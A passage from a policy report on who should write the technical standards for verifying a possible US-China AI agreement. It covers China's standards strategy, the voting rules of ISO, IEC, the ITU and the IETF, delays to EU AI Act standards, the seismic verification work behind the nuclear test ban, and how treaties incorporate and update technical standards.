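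The AI plan also lists chips, computing equipment and data centres as subjects for standards. In 2025 the industry ministry issued a separate plan to connect the country's public computing resources, with uniform identifiers and interfaces, so that data centres could sell each other spare capacity. An inventory of these resources could be a useful starting point for compute accounting, although it would presumably leave out military sites. It would also need a convention for counting capacity, because Chinese reports of national computing capacity have used both 32-bit and 16-bit operations, which give very different totals for the same chips.

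China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai in July 2025, pursues some of these aims internationally. It supports a leading role for ISO, IEC and the ITU in AI standards, and calls for common standards for computing power and for the energy and water that AI consumes. The stated purposes are cheaper infrastructure and less environmental damage, but a standard for measuring a data centre's energy use would partly overlap with the power metering used to verify an AI agreement.

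### How much influence China has gained

Chinese participation has grown quickly from a low base. The US-China Business Council counted 73 per cent more Chinese secretariats in ISO committees in 2020 than in 2011, and 67 per cent more in the IEC than in 2012. A secretariat organises a committee's work, circulates drafts and runs ballots. In the early 2020s, Germany and the United States still held more ISO secretariats than China.

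Chinese nationals have also led all three organisations. Zhang Xiaogang was president of ISO from 2015 to 2017, Shu Yinbiao was president of the IEC from 2020 to 2022, and Houlin Zhao ran the ITU from 2015 to 2022. At a Shanghai forum in 2026, Zhao named standards, connectivity and partnership as keys to AI governance, according to Fudan University. But the leader of such an organisation cannot control how its members vote. Zhao was in office when Chinese companies and officials proposed New IP, which the ITU never adopted.

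| Measure | China's position |
|---|---|
| Share of all ISO and IEC standards written under Chinese leadership | Under 2 per cent in the late 2010s, by Chinese officials' own estimates |
| Secretariat of SC 42 | Held by the United States |
| Leadership of SC 42's five original working groups | One, on computational methods |
| ITU proposals on surveillance technology, about 2016 to 2019 | All from Chinese companies, with about half approved |

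The figures for adopted standards understate China's current activity because they include decades in which China hardly took part. The surveillance figure, which the Financial Times reported in 2019, overstates China's broader role in standard-setting. Chinese companies dominated that subject partly because few others brought such proposals to the ITU.

China has one vote in SC 42, the same as Ireland. At the main ballot, a draft needs support from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, with no more than a quarter of all votes against, so China needs many allies to pass a text and a fair number to block one. Counting secretariats does not measure influence over details, which can depend heavily on a draft's editor, as the Dual_EC affair showed. For an AI agreement, the working group on computational methods matters more than such counts because it is the natural place in SC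 42 for a project on counting training compute.

### A state campaign or a late arrival

Many American and European officials regard this growth as a state campaign for control. They can point to the party's authorship of the 2021 outline, the subsidies, and the public pressure on Lenovo after it voted against a Huawei proposal. The surveillance proposals also raise the concern that governments that buy Chinese equipment will adopt the Chinese government's ideas about what the equipment is for.

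On the other reading, China is doing what other industrial countries have long done, but started later. Its companies now make much of the world's telecoms equipment and have patents to defend. The 85 per cent target requires China to adopt other countries' work on a large scale. Paying companies for each standard also tends to produce many weak proposals, which is a poor way to gain control of a committee. Other governments treat standards as strategic too. The United States published a national strategy for standards in critical technologies in 2023, and the European Union changed its rules in 2022 so that only national bodies from the European Economic Area decide on the standards it commissions.

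The evidence supports parts of both accounts. The state sets the direction and pays some of the costs, while companies pursue their own interests and sometimes oppose each other. The United States Studies Centre found that China was the most active participant in ISO and IEC but had not captured either, which is compatible with both accounts.

Because the state directs standards work in China, Beijing could make Chinese data centres follow a metering standard it had accepted far more quickly than a market would. For the same reason, foreign governments could not treat approval by several Chinese companies and institutes as independent confirmation that a verification method was sound. A joint committee would need to get independent checks by pairing experts from the two countries, since adding Chinese members would not provide them.

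### Who should set the safety criteria

Chinese officials now discuss some of the dangers that would motivate an AI agreement. TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and a second version followed a year later. The framework covers the loss of human control over AI and the danger that models could spread the knowledge needed for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It recommends grading risks and taking precautions throughout a system's life, but it contains no test that two laboratories could repeat and no procedure for showing a foreign government the results.

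President Xi Jinping raised similar concerns on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai in person for the first time. He called for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to always remain under human control (Xi 2026, *Full text*). He wanted countries to coordinate their technical standards as part of a global framework, with an important role for the United Nations. He also asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a familiar Chinese criticism of American export controls.

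Outside specialists disagree about how significant the speech is. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University collection of comments on the conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech was Xi's first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She doubts that it shows concern about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. "Control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a modest but real change, which she links to Chinese models approaching the quality of the best American ones. The difference directly affects verification, because a government worried about runaway systems, unlike one worried about political content, has a reason to let others test for them.

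Chinese scholars have been more specific about testing. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong Ting (2026) of Tsinghua University in Beijing uses Anthropic's Mythos as an example. Dong complains that the standards for classifying such a model come mostly from American institutions and apply to American companies' products, that outsiders cannot tell who assessed the model, and that access to it follows political alliances more closely than safety records. Dong argues that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy.

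This complaint has some force, because China does not belong to the evaluation network whose guidance came out in July. It is less convincing about motives, since evaluators such as METR have published findings that embarrassed the companies they assessed. Dong also concedes that an open promise of safety without outside checks gives Washington little reassurance.

Dong's proposed remedy closely resembles Western work on verification. Dong wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, and systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Cryptography would let a developer prove such facts without revealing the model's weights. Because models change quickly and may recognise a test, the checks would have to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. Dong argues that governments should build this verification system now, while they still distrust each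 other, as they did with arms control during the Cold War.

In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), also at Tsinghua, sees room for the two countries to converge on evaluation methods and on what to expect from testing before release. Xiao suggests a joint technical working group that meets regularly as a possible first step. Since direct contact between Chinese and American researchers has become harder, the group could meet online or in third countries. Xiao also acknowledges that Beijing has not publicly set out an agenda for its AI dialogue with Washington. Scholars' proposals therefore cannot be taken as the government's position.

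A broader group came to similar conclusions in November. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) had contributors from Huawei, ZTE, Alibaba Cloud and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, as well as the British Standards Institution and the University of Cambridge. The conference itself is an international organisation based in Beijing. The report proposes three levels of verification:

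- reviewing a developer's safety commitments and the records of how it kept them
- testing how models and systems behave
- exploring technical methods, including hardware attestation and audits that protect privacy.

For evaluations, it recommends protocols that specify the risk categories, the test conditions and how results are presented. Countries would first exchange methods and test models jointly, and only later explore recognising each other's results. That order is sensible because the group's survey of 24 countries found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for recognising certificates, settling disputes and enforcing decisions across borders, compared with about two-thirds for writing standards.

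The proposals exclude military AI, define advanced models by capability with no training compute threshold, and represent no country's official position. They concern cooperation between regulators and companies and contain little about states that set out to cheat. But they show that engineers from China's largest technology companies can put their names to a text that mentions hardware attestation, which would be unlikely if the government had ruled the subject out.

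### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will be based (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). Eight more, including Iran, Tanzania and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month, according to CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026).

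Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement. Three days later, the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify it and put the number of founding members at 38 (曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The United States has not joined. The ministry still described starting the organisation's operations as a future step.

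WAICO's planned work has little to do with verification. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026) lists three areas. The first priority is helping developing countries acquire AI skills and technology. The others are matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them, and supporting the United Nations' role in governing AI. Officials assured future members that joining would not place unnecessary constraints on their AI development, so it would be awkward for WAICO to send inspectors into their data centres.

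The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the launch of WAICO and called it a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi had proposed in 2023 (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China describes it as a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. She notes that earlier Chinese attempts to found technology organisations have had little success, and wants to see a broader range of members before she believes in this one. Xiao reports that some in Washington regard it as an answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that coordinates supply chains for AI. WAICO may be useful for training and trade, but this reputation would make it harder for American inspectors to trust a verification method it had written.

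### American aims and Chinese export controls

The United States has been equally open about competing. America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, has a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies, including the ITU. It accuses Chinese companies of trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The plan directs the State and Commerce Departments to use the American position in these bodies to promote innovation and American values and to "counter authoritarian influence".

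An American delegation could follow the plan and still agree to a method for counting operations, because the plan does not reject international standards. But it makes any concession to a Chinese draft harder to defend at home. The plan also recommends exploring location checks on advanced chips to keep the chips out of "countries of concern". China therefore first encountered location checks, one of the main verification methods, as a way to enforce export controls against it.

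On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Technology already public through papers or open-source releases would be exempt, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

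These controls could apply to standards meetings. China's general rules on technology exports cover transfers abroad through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. If a Chinese engineer explained an unpublished cluster design to a foreign working group, that might count as such cooperation. The risk is greatest for the information the committee would need most. Deciding where to place network taps in the largest clusters requires knowing how the chips are connected, and setting a fair figure for utilisation requires performance data that companies rarely publish.

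A company could get around the restriction by publishing its contribution before the meeting, because public technology is exempt. But a Chinese engineer might have to publish an idea first or ask for permission, whereas the American exemption lets an engineer bring an unpublished idea to a qualifying meeting. The Chinese government could remove this difference by adding an exemption for standards work to the final list. Its decision would be a good early sign of how seriously it takes joint drafting.

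### What Beijing would probably accept

China has announced no position on who should write verification methods for an AI agreement, so its preferences can only be inferred from its plans, past conduct and the views of people close to its institutions.

ISO and IEC are the venues most likely to be acceptable. China's action plan names them, SAC controls the Chinese position there, and both countries already sit on SC 42. Beijing would probably welcome the ITU at least as much, because governments decide there, but the American plan singles it out as a place to resist China. A network of institutes to which China does not belong, or a method published by NIST alone, would invite Dong's objection. For anything secret, a joint group of government experts like the one Xiao suggests seems more plausible than any open committee.

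| Method | Probable Chinese response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Counting operations and metering power | Willing to help write it | Calls for common standards on computing power and energy |
| Testing for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | Willing if both sides design the tests | Dong, Xiao and the World Internet Conference |
| Signed evidence from chips | Only with Chinese cryptography and a root of trust that China can examine | Its insistence on its own methods in the security chip standard |
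| Chips that report their location | Opposed while the purpose is to enforce American export controls | Its summons to Nvidia over the H20 |
| Recording network traffic and repeating calculations | Uncertain | Interest in audits that protect privacy, but new controls on cluster technology |

Requiring foreign inspectors would not necessarily keep China out of an AI agreement, since it already admits OPCW inspectors to its chemical plants. It accepted them under a treaty that it helped negotiate and that applies the same rules to every member. An AI agreement that placed meters only in countries that import American chips would lack both features.

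China would probably also accept a way of counting compute long before it accepted a limit. American companies have more advanced chips, and a limit set while they are ahead could preserve their lead, depending on how high it was. Chinese negotiators would then have good reason to check the counting rules for hidden advantages. Counting operations in all number formats equally, for example, would favour the side whose chips get the most useful training out of each operation.

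## Choosing the body to host each method

China would probably accept ISO and IEC as hosts, but each host also has to suit the method it takes on. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for AI treaties, lists three kinds of candidate for writing international AI standards: existing bodies such as ISO and IEC, the government institutes that test AI models, and a new international organisation that would also monitor compliance. Counting training compute, attesting chips and testing models do not all need the same host, because some of this work is much more settled than the rest and some of it has to stay secret.

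### Eight things to look for in a host

A body's membership matters most, because neither power is likely to trust a standard that its own engineers had no part in developing. The approval rules matter almost as much, since they determine who can block a standard. The host also has to keep pace with the technology and attract people who understand it.

Choosing a host involves a tradeoff between openness and secrecy. Publishing a method lets outsiders search it for hidden flaws, but questions about building weapons cannot be public. If the host has links to accreditation, the parties can use laboratories whose competence has already been checked, as the OPCW does. If the agreement covers military computing, the host must also be willing to discuss that subject.

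The table applies these criteria to seven possible hosts. Consortia choose their own rules, so the entries for them describe common practice.

| | ISO/IEC | ITU | IEEE | IETF | Industry consortium | Network of AI safety institutes | Group set up by the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China and US both take part | Yes, through national bodies | Yes, as states | Yes, as engineers and companies | Yes, as engineers | Sometimes | US only | Yes |
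| Who can block a text | Just over a quarter of votes | One state, if the text affects policy | Just over a quarter of votes | Nobody alone; chairs judge | Often the founders or largest members | Members work by informal agreement | Either power, if the parties choose |
| Speed | 18 to 36 months | About two months to approve a finished technical draft | Up to four years per project | No deadline, often several years | Varies, often faster | 20 months from first joint test to the July 2026 guidance | Depends on the two governments |
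| Technical depth | Measurement and management | Networks | Electronics | Security protocols | Members' own products | Model testing | Whoever the parties appoint |
| Open documents | Members see drafts; most final texts cost money | Members see drafts; final texts are free | Participants see drafts; most final texts cost money | Everything is public and free | Varies | Some guidance is public | The parties decide |
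| Can handle secrets | No | No | No | No | Trade secrets only | Within each institute | Yes |
| Link to accreditation | Strong | Weak | Some | None | Some certify products | None yet | Can require ISO/IEC 17025 |
| Military subjects | Little practice | Its constitution leaves military radio to states | Little practice | Little practice | Depends on members | Some institutes work with security agencies | Yes |

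A closed consortium or a secret treaty group would need separate permission from the US government, because the exemption from US export controls covers only standards work meant for publication.

### What it takes to pass or block a text

Until this year, ISO, IEC and their joint committee on information technology each had their own variations on the rules. *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026) announced one common set, due to take effect on 5 October. Under these Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), a new standard normally passes through four decisions. Countries that commit to working and voting in a committee are its participating members, and others may observe.

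| Stage | Who decides | Usual time for votes or comments |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Two-thirds of the participating members that vote, with at least five offering experts in a large committee | 12 weeks |
| Committee draft | The chair, who judges whether there is consensus | 8 weeks |
| Enquiry draft | All national bodies, by ballot | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | All national bodies, by ballot | 6 weeks |

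The votes and comment periods alone add up to 38 weeks. Each of the two ballots passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and negative votes submitted without a technical reason do not count.

SC 42 has 45 participating members and 25 observers, according to the University of Oxford study *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025). If all 45 participating members vote and nobody else does, a draft needs 34 votes in favour, because it fails with more than 11 against. A two-thirds majority would be only 30 votes, which would leave 15 against.

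| Case | In favour | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 participating members vote | 30 | 15 | Fails, with 33% against |
| All 45 vote | 33 | 12 | Fails, with 27% against |
| All 45 vote | 34 | 11 | Passes, with 24% against |
| One of 12 opponents gives no technical reason | 33 | 11 | Passes, with exactly 25% against |
| 20 of the 45 abstain | 18 | 7 | Fails, with 28% against |
| 15 observers join the 45 and all support the draft | 45 | 15 | Passes, with exactly 25% against |

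A great power acting alone therefore cannot block a text. It needs 11 allies if everyone votes, but only six if 20 members abstain. Roberts and Ziosi heard that members from poorer countries often abstain. A government whose objection is purely political also has to find a technical reason for it. If the reason is not clearly technical, the committee's leaders raise it with the national body, and ISO and IEC's management can settle the dispute.

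Opposition counts for even less at the committee stage. The chair and the other leaders must listen to sustained opposition and try in good faith to resolve it, but they may go ahead if they fail. The opponent can then appeal.

Under these rules, a method could pass even if the United States or China voted against it. A method that both wanted could also fail, since European countries hold more than a dozen of the seats in SC 42. A successful ballot would show that experts from many countries found the method technically acceptable, but the United States and China would each still have to accept the finished text separately.

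A single government has far more power at the ITU. If a text has implications for regulation or policy, one member state can prevent its approval at the decisive meeting. Purely technical texts go through a faster procedure in which blocking takes two states, but a state that sees policy implications can ask for the stricter procedure. A standard for checking an arms agreement would be easy to block this way, and a country with no large data centres could delay it to win concessions on other issues.

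The IETF does not count votes. The chairs of a working group must make sure the group considers every objection, but it does not have to satisfy every objector. Governments have no seats, so neither power could formally give or refuse its consent there. Some participants might also resist parts of the work. In 2000 the IETF decided not to consider requirements for wiretapping when it writes standards. Network taps in a data centre are different because the owner would have agreed to them, but someone would probably compare the two.

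An agreement between two powers needs a rule that lets either power block a text but gives no third country that right. None of the existing bodies has such a rule. A group set up by the agreement could adopt one, but either side could then stall the work.

### Speed, and who stays away

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 specialists, including people who write standards at the formal bodies, people in competing institutions such as consortia, and users of standards in government and business. They wanted this range because people who write standards have an interest in their own institution doing the work. One interviewee said that some standards writers see every problem as a job for ISO.

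Interviewees thought well of the formal bodies' reputation, procedures and broad membership, but few companies were adopting their AI standards. Most companies were not required to use them, and consortia and AI safety institutes were publishing similar documents faster. ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. Shorter procedures exist for texts already finished by an outside organisation, but Roberts and Ziosi consider even these slow for AI, and the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own design approved.

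Participation was uneven. OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI were largely absent. They have no tradition of standards work and little commercial need for it, because AI models work without a common standard, unlike internet devices, which need one to communicate. Some older technology companies were very active and placed experts in several national committees, which gave them influence over more than one vote. Civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries struggled to keep up. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Efforts to include more people also slowed the work, because new arrivals reopened questions the group had nearly settled.

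Roberts and Ziosi conclude that formal bodies should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, which experts understand well, and especially on management procedures that auditors can certify. Faster organisations should write the detailed "leading-edge" specifications. For example, a formal standard might describe how to organise an evaluation, while the consortium MLCommons supplies the test. MLCommons already has a formal link to SC 42, but the links between SC 42 and the AI safety institutes appeared weak.

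They also considered whether newer organisations should replace the formal bodies, as the IETF did for internet standards after ISO's attempts had little success. They rejected this because companies gain directly when their networks connect, but have much less reason to agree on limiting harm unless governments push them. Formal bodies already have ties to governments and certifiers.

The case study was on fairness in language models and was not designed to represent other subjects. Fairness is especially hard to standardise internationally. One interviewee pointed out that an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination in hiring would be illegal to apply in Britain. Another contrasted fairness with the traditional work of standards bodies: "Here is the measurement. Here is the metric." Counting operations is much closer to that traditional work, although whether the count includes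 recomputation can determine which developers exceed a limit. Low adoption would also matter less, because an agreement could make the standard compulsory.

The finding about speed applies to some methods more than others. The rules for placing and sealing an electricity meter will still be useful in three years, while a set of hacking tasks may be too easy for new models before the first ballot closes. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached its final ballot after 36 months, though they can extend the limit once by up to 12 months. Time spent on trials between laboratories doesn't count towards the limit, so laboratories in both countries could spend a year measuring the same servers without using up the committee's time.

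If leading developers stayed away, the committee's measurements would be a bigger problem than its fairness. It cannot set a realistic figure for chip utilisation without data from people who run very large training jobs, so it would have to guess. The two governments would have to make their own companies send engineers.

### Europe's late standards and the summit in Seoul

The EU's AI Act shows the risk of making a law depend on standards that do not yet exist. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one. The first standard intended to give companies a recognised way to comply came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest are still in development, according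 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, the kind that an international agreement would be most likely to restrict.

Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, points to the size of the task and to disputes among hundreds of experts about working methods and the right to participate. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked their AI committee to set up a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus. The Commission has since proposed changes to speed up European standardisation in general, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In the European Ombudsman's *Commission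 asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Teresa Anjinho calls on the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent.

A treaty standard for counting operations would be narrower than this programme, which has to turn broad legal requirements into procedures for many industries. The one finished document supports Roberts and Ziosi's advice, because it covers quality management, a subject on which ISO has published standards since 1987. The consequences of the delay are more worrying for an AI agreement. EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready, and the last of those rules will not apply until August 2028. If duties under an AI agreement began only once a standard was ready, a government could postpone them by dragging out the drafting.

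ISO, IEC and the ITU announced their own priorities for AI at a summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) counts about 270 participants from 49 countries, while its news item, ITU's *Key international organizations align on AI standards*, gives more than 300 from 65. The three bodies made four commitments:

- to consider the social setting of AI, as well as the technology, when they write standards
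- to improve their understanding of how standards affect human rights
- to involve a wider range of people in developing and applying standards
- to work with governments and companies on training and skills.

None of these is about measurement or verification. Involving more people could make the results more widely acceptable, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviews suggest it could also slow the work. The statement does not rule out a project on verification, but a government that wants one will have to propose it and find the experts.

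Dividing a standard into parts could help with the delays. In *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose documents made of versioned modules, so that each can change along with the technology. Their proposal is for machine-readable labels that report a model's bias, energy use and data sources. For verification, the same approach would let a slow body keep the stable modules while a smaller group revised the others.

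### How seismologists prepared for the nuclear test ban

Governments could also appoint their own experts before there is an agreement to verify. They did this for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which bans all nuclear explosions. Underground tests were the hardest to detect. Their seismic waves can resemble those of an earthquake, so a verifier needs recordings from many places.

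Early attempts relied on occasional conferences. In 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva and discussed a network of about 170 monitoring posts, which nobody built. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that after another short meeting in 1973, two young Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, decided that such meetings would never produce a working system. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from governments. In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Group of Scientific Experts.

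Console, an Italian seismologist who took part in the group, lists members from both sides of the Cold War. His list for the first session, in August 1976, does not include the Soviet Union or Britain, but both had joined by the fourth session a year later. A Chinese expert was present by 1986. The group met for four weeks a year, while hundreds of people in their home countries built stations and analysed data.

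By 1978 it had a basic design, with more than 50 stations, a system for exchanging data, and international centres to process the results. Because communications were slow, each station would routinely send only a few figures about each signal, such as its time and strength. Others could request the full recording if an event looked suspicious. The network taps described earlier also separate routine reports from full data.

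The group then tested the design, using earthquakes as its main source of signals. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, describes three large trials:

| Trial | Scale | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Short reports on each signal, analysed in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
| 1991 | Similar | Digital recordings as well, with a fourth centre in Canberra |
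| 1995–2000 | 60 countries, with 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations | Continuous data from the primary stations, analysed at one centre near Washington |

According to a report to the Conference on Disarmament, the experts sent their reports for the 1984 trial over the existing network that weather services use to exchange observations. The World Meteorological Organization, which coordinates that network, helped again in 1991.

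Treaty negotiations began only in 1994. Their mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, required negotiators to take the group's work into account. The negotiators adopted a seismic network based on the group's design, and the centre near Washington later transferred its software to the treaty's organisation in Vienna.

Dahlman, who chaired the group from 1983, credits its success to a long mandate, stable leadership and a formal link to governments. He writes that this link made it easier for states to send experts and invest in stations and trials. The work did not commit anyone to start negotiations. As chairman, he had an interest in judging the group favourably, but the science has some independent support. According to the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, when the Cold War ended, researchers compared the recordings of a large Norwegian station with American and Soviet records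 of their nuclear tests and found that the station had detected them all.

Technical preparation could not produce the political will for a treaty. Governments restricted the group of scientific experts to seismology for political reasons, although a complete monitoring system also needed other sensors. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it. The commission in Vienna continues to prepare the monitoring system for the treaty's entry into force (CTBTO, 2026).

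Seismologists also had advantages that AI engineers lack. Earthquakes provided test signals every day, and a station in Norway could record an explosion in Kazakhstan without anyone's permission. AI experts would have to create their own test signals. Each side could run a training job on a civilian research cluster, let the other side calculate the job's size from meter readings, and then reveal the true size. The experts would need access to both clusters, but neither country would have to open a military or commercial site.

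The seismologists needed less than two of their twenty years for the basic design, and spent much of the rest waiting for better computers and for governments willing to negotiate. Twenty years would be far too long for AI, but a joint AI group could start with chips and meters that already exist. It would have to revise its methods more often, because chips change faster than the behaviour of seismic waves.

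### A host for each method

ISO and IEC are the best hosts for counting training compute, working with a joint technical group that the United States and China appoint. Both countries sit on SC 42, the subject is mostly measurement, and laboratories could apply the resulting standard under their existing accreditation system. Another subcommittee of SC 42's parent committee already publishes a standard for calculating how much of a data centre's electricity reaches its computers. SC 42 could write the counting rules and the instructions for placing, calibrating and sealing meters. The joint group would run the trials on research clusters and maintain the figures that change with each generation of chips, such as operations per joule.

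A group with only two member countries could not propose a project to ISO and IEC directly, because they accept proposals from outside organisations only if membership is open worldwide or across a broad region. China's SAC and the American National Standards Institute, which represents the United States at ISO, could submit the proposal together. They would need at least three other countries to offer experts, which would also bring in some people who work for neither China nor the United States.

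For attestation, the IETF should keep the message formats. It has already published the most important ones, engineers from both countries can take part, and every draft is public, so anyone can look for hidden flaws. But the IETF is slow. Its attestation group was formed in 2019 and published its format for signed claims only in 2025. The joint technical group should therefore write the profile that states which options are required, including cryptography acceptable to both sides, and decide how to examine sample chips. At first, it should also handle the formats for traffic records and recomputation, because these still depend on pilot projects and the IETF might not want them. Once the formats are stable, the group could offer them to the IETF or to ISO and IEC.

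The joint group should be the main host for model testing. The tests go out of date quickly, and the questions about weapons have to stay secret, which rules out every open body. The network of AI safety institutes has the most experience, but China is not a member. The joint group could use the network's published guidance as a first draft, provided Chinese experts were free to change it. SC 42 could take over the parts that no longer change much, such as definitions, statistical methods and the report format, and add them to its series on testing AI.

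This division depends heavily on a group that does not exist. If the two governments failed to create it, work on counting compute could still begin, because any national body may propose a project to ISO and IEC. Work on attestation would continue for commercial reasons, but without the profile that an inspector needs. Shared tests for dangerous abilities would suffer most, since no existing body includes both countries and can keep the test questions secret.

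## Writing a standard into an agreement and keeping it current

Once ISO and IEC had published a counting method, the agreement would still have to make it binding. Treaties have incorporated standards before, as Cihon noted in the United Nations University's *AI & Global Governance* (2019). Negotiators can cite one edition, cite whatever edition is current, copy the text into an annex, or let a body set up by the treaty approve methods. Their choice determines who can later change a state's obligations, and how quickly.

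### Four ways to cite a method

The Radio Regulations, the treaty that divides radio frequencies among their users, rely on technical recommendations that the ITU revises often. The treaty members' resolution *Use of incorporation by reference in the Radio Regulations* (ITU, 2019) requires every binding reference to contain the word "shall" and to name the exact version, such as "Recommendation ITU-R M.541-8". The cited text then has the same legal status as the treaty. If engineers revise it, the old version stays binding until governments adopt the new one at a world radio conference, held every three or four years.

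The conferences review these dated references as a standing agenda item. Before the 2023 conference, for example, members of the APT, the Asia-Pacific telecoms organisation, agreed to update the reference to M.585, which covers the identity numbers of ships' radios. The Uganda Communications Commission's *Brief on AI 2* (2026), in which "AI" means "agenda item", lists the options for the next conference, in 2027, as updating a reference, keeping it or deferring the decision.

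With a dated reference, each state knows exactly what it has accepted, but the text becomes outdated. In an AI agreement, inspectors might have to calculate with figures for chips that data centres had already replaced.

Food trade rules use undated references. Article 3.1 of the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* requires members to base their food safety measures on international standards where they exist. According to the FAO, the UN's food agency, the agreement names the Codex Alimentarius Commission as the source of those standards, but it doesn't specify an edition. A country that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the agreement, and one that wants stricter rules needs a scientific justification.

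A vote in the commission can therefore change the legal position of every WTO member. In 2012 the commission approved residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs leaner, by 69 votes to 67. The United States supported the limits, while China and the European Union, which had banned the drug, opposed them. An AI agreement with an undated reference to a standard would carry a similar risk. If a committee decided by majority that recomputation counts towards the total, a training run that was legal the week before could exceed the limit.

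Copying the standard's text into an annex prevents such surprises. A United Nations regulation on vehicle noise did this for the test track surface, with specifications based on ISO 10844:1994 that anyone could read without buying the standard. But ISO issued new editions in 2011 and 2014, and governments had to amend the regulation separately to catch up.

The fourth option is to give a treaty body the power to approve methods. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote. The standards take effect unless a majority of member states disapprove, and a state that cannot follow one may notify the organisation that its own practice differs. Airlines can plan around such differences, but in an AI agreement, a party that declined to follow the agreed counting method would escape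 verification.

Shipping rules cite a dated standard but leave room to replace it. In 2018 China proposed that the International Maritime Organization (IMO) make ISO 8754:2003 or ISO 14596:2007 the mandatory test for sulphur in ships' fuel, to avoid disputes, according to *MEPC 72*, a report by the marine fuel industry's association, IBIA. The definition in IMO's *Procedures for sampling and verification of the sulphur content of fuel oil* requires a test "in accordance with a standard acceptable to the Organization", and a footnote refers to ISO 8754:2003. Laboratories therefore know which test to use, and the IMO can accept another later without rewriting the definition.

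An AI agreement could divide the material similarly. The treaty would contain the limit and cite a specific edition of the counting rules. A commission of government representatives, in which the United States and China each had a veto, would approve changes to the figures that go out of date fastest, such as each chip's peak rate and the number of operations per joule.

### How the chemical lists changed after Salisbury

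The Chemical Weapons Convention has a quick procedure of this kind. According to its Article XV, *Amendments*, an ordinary amendment needs a special conference, a majority of all member states with none voting against, and ratification by every state that voted in favour. Technical and administrative changes to the annexes need no ratification, and neither do changes to the lists of chemicals:

1. A state sends a proposal to the Director-General, who evaluates it within 60 days.
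2. The Executive Council makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If no state objects in the next 90 days, the recommendation becomes final.
4. If a state objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session.
5. An approved change binds every member 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council or Conference chooses another period.

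The negotiators excluded some provisions on challenge inspections, which one state can demand at short notice in another, so that nobody could weaken those provisions in this way. An AI agreement could similarly exclude the compute limit and inspectors' right of access.

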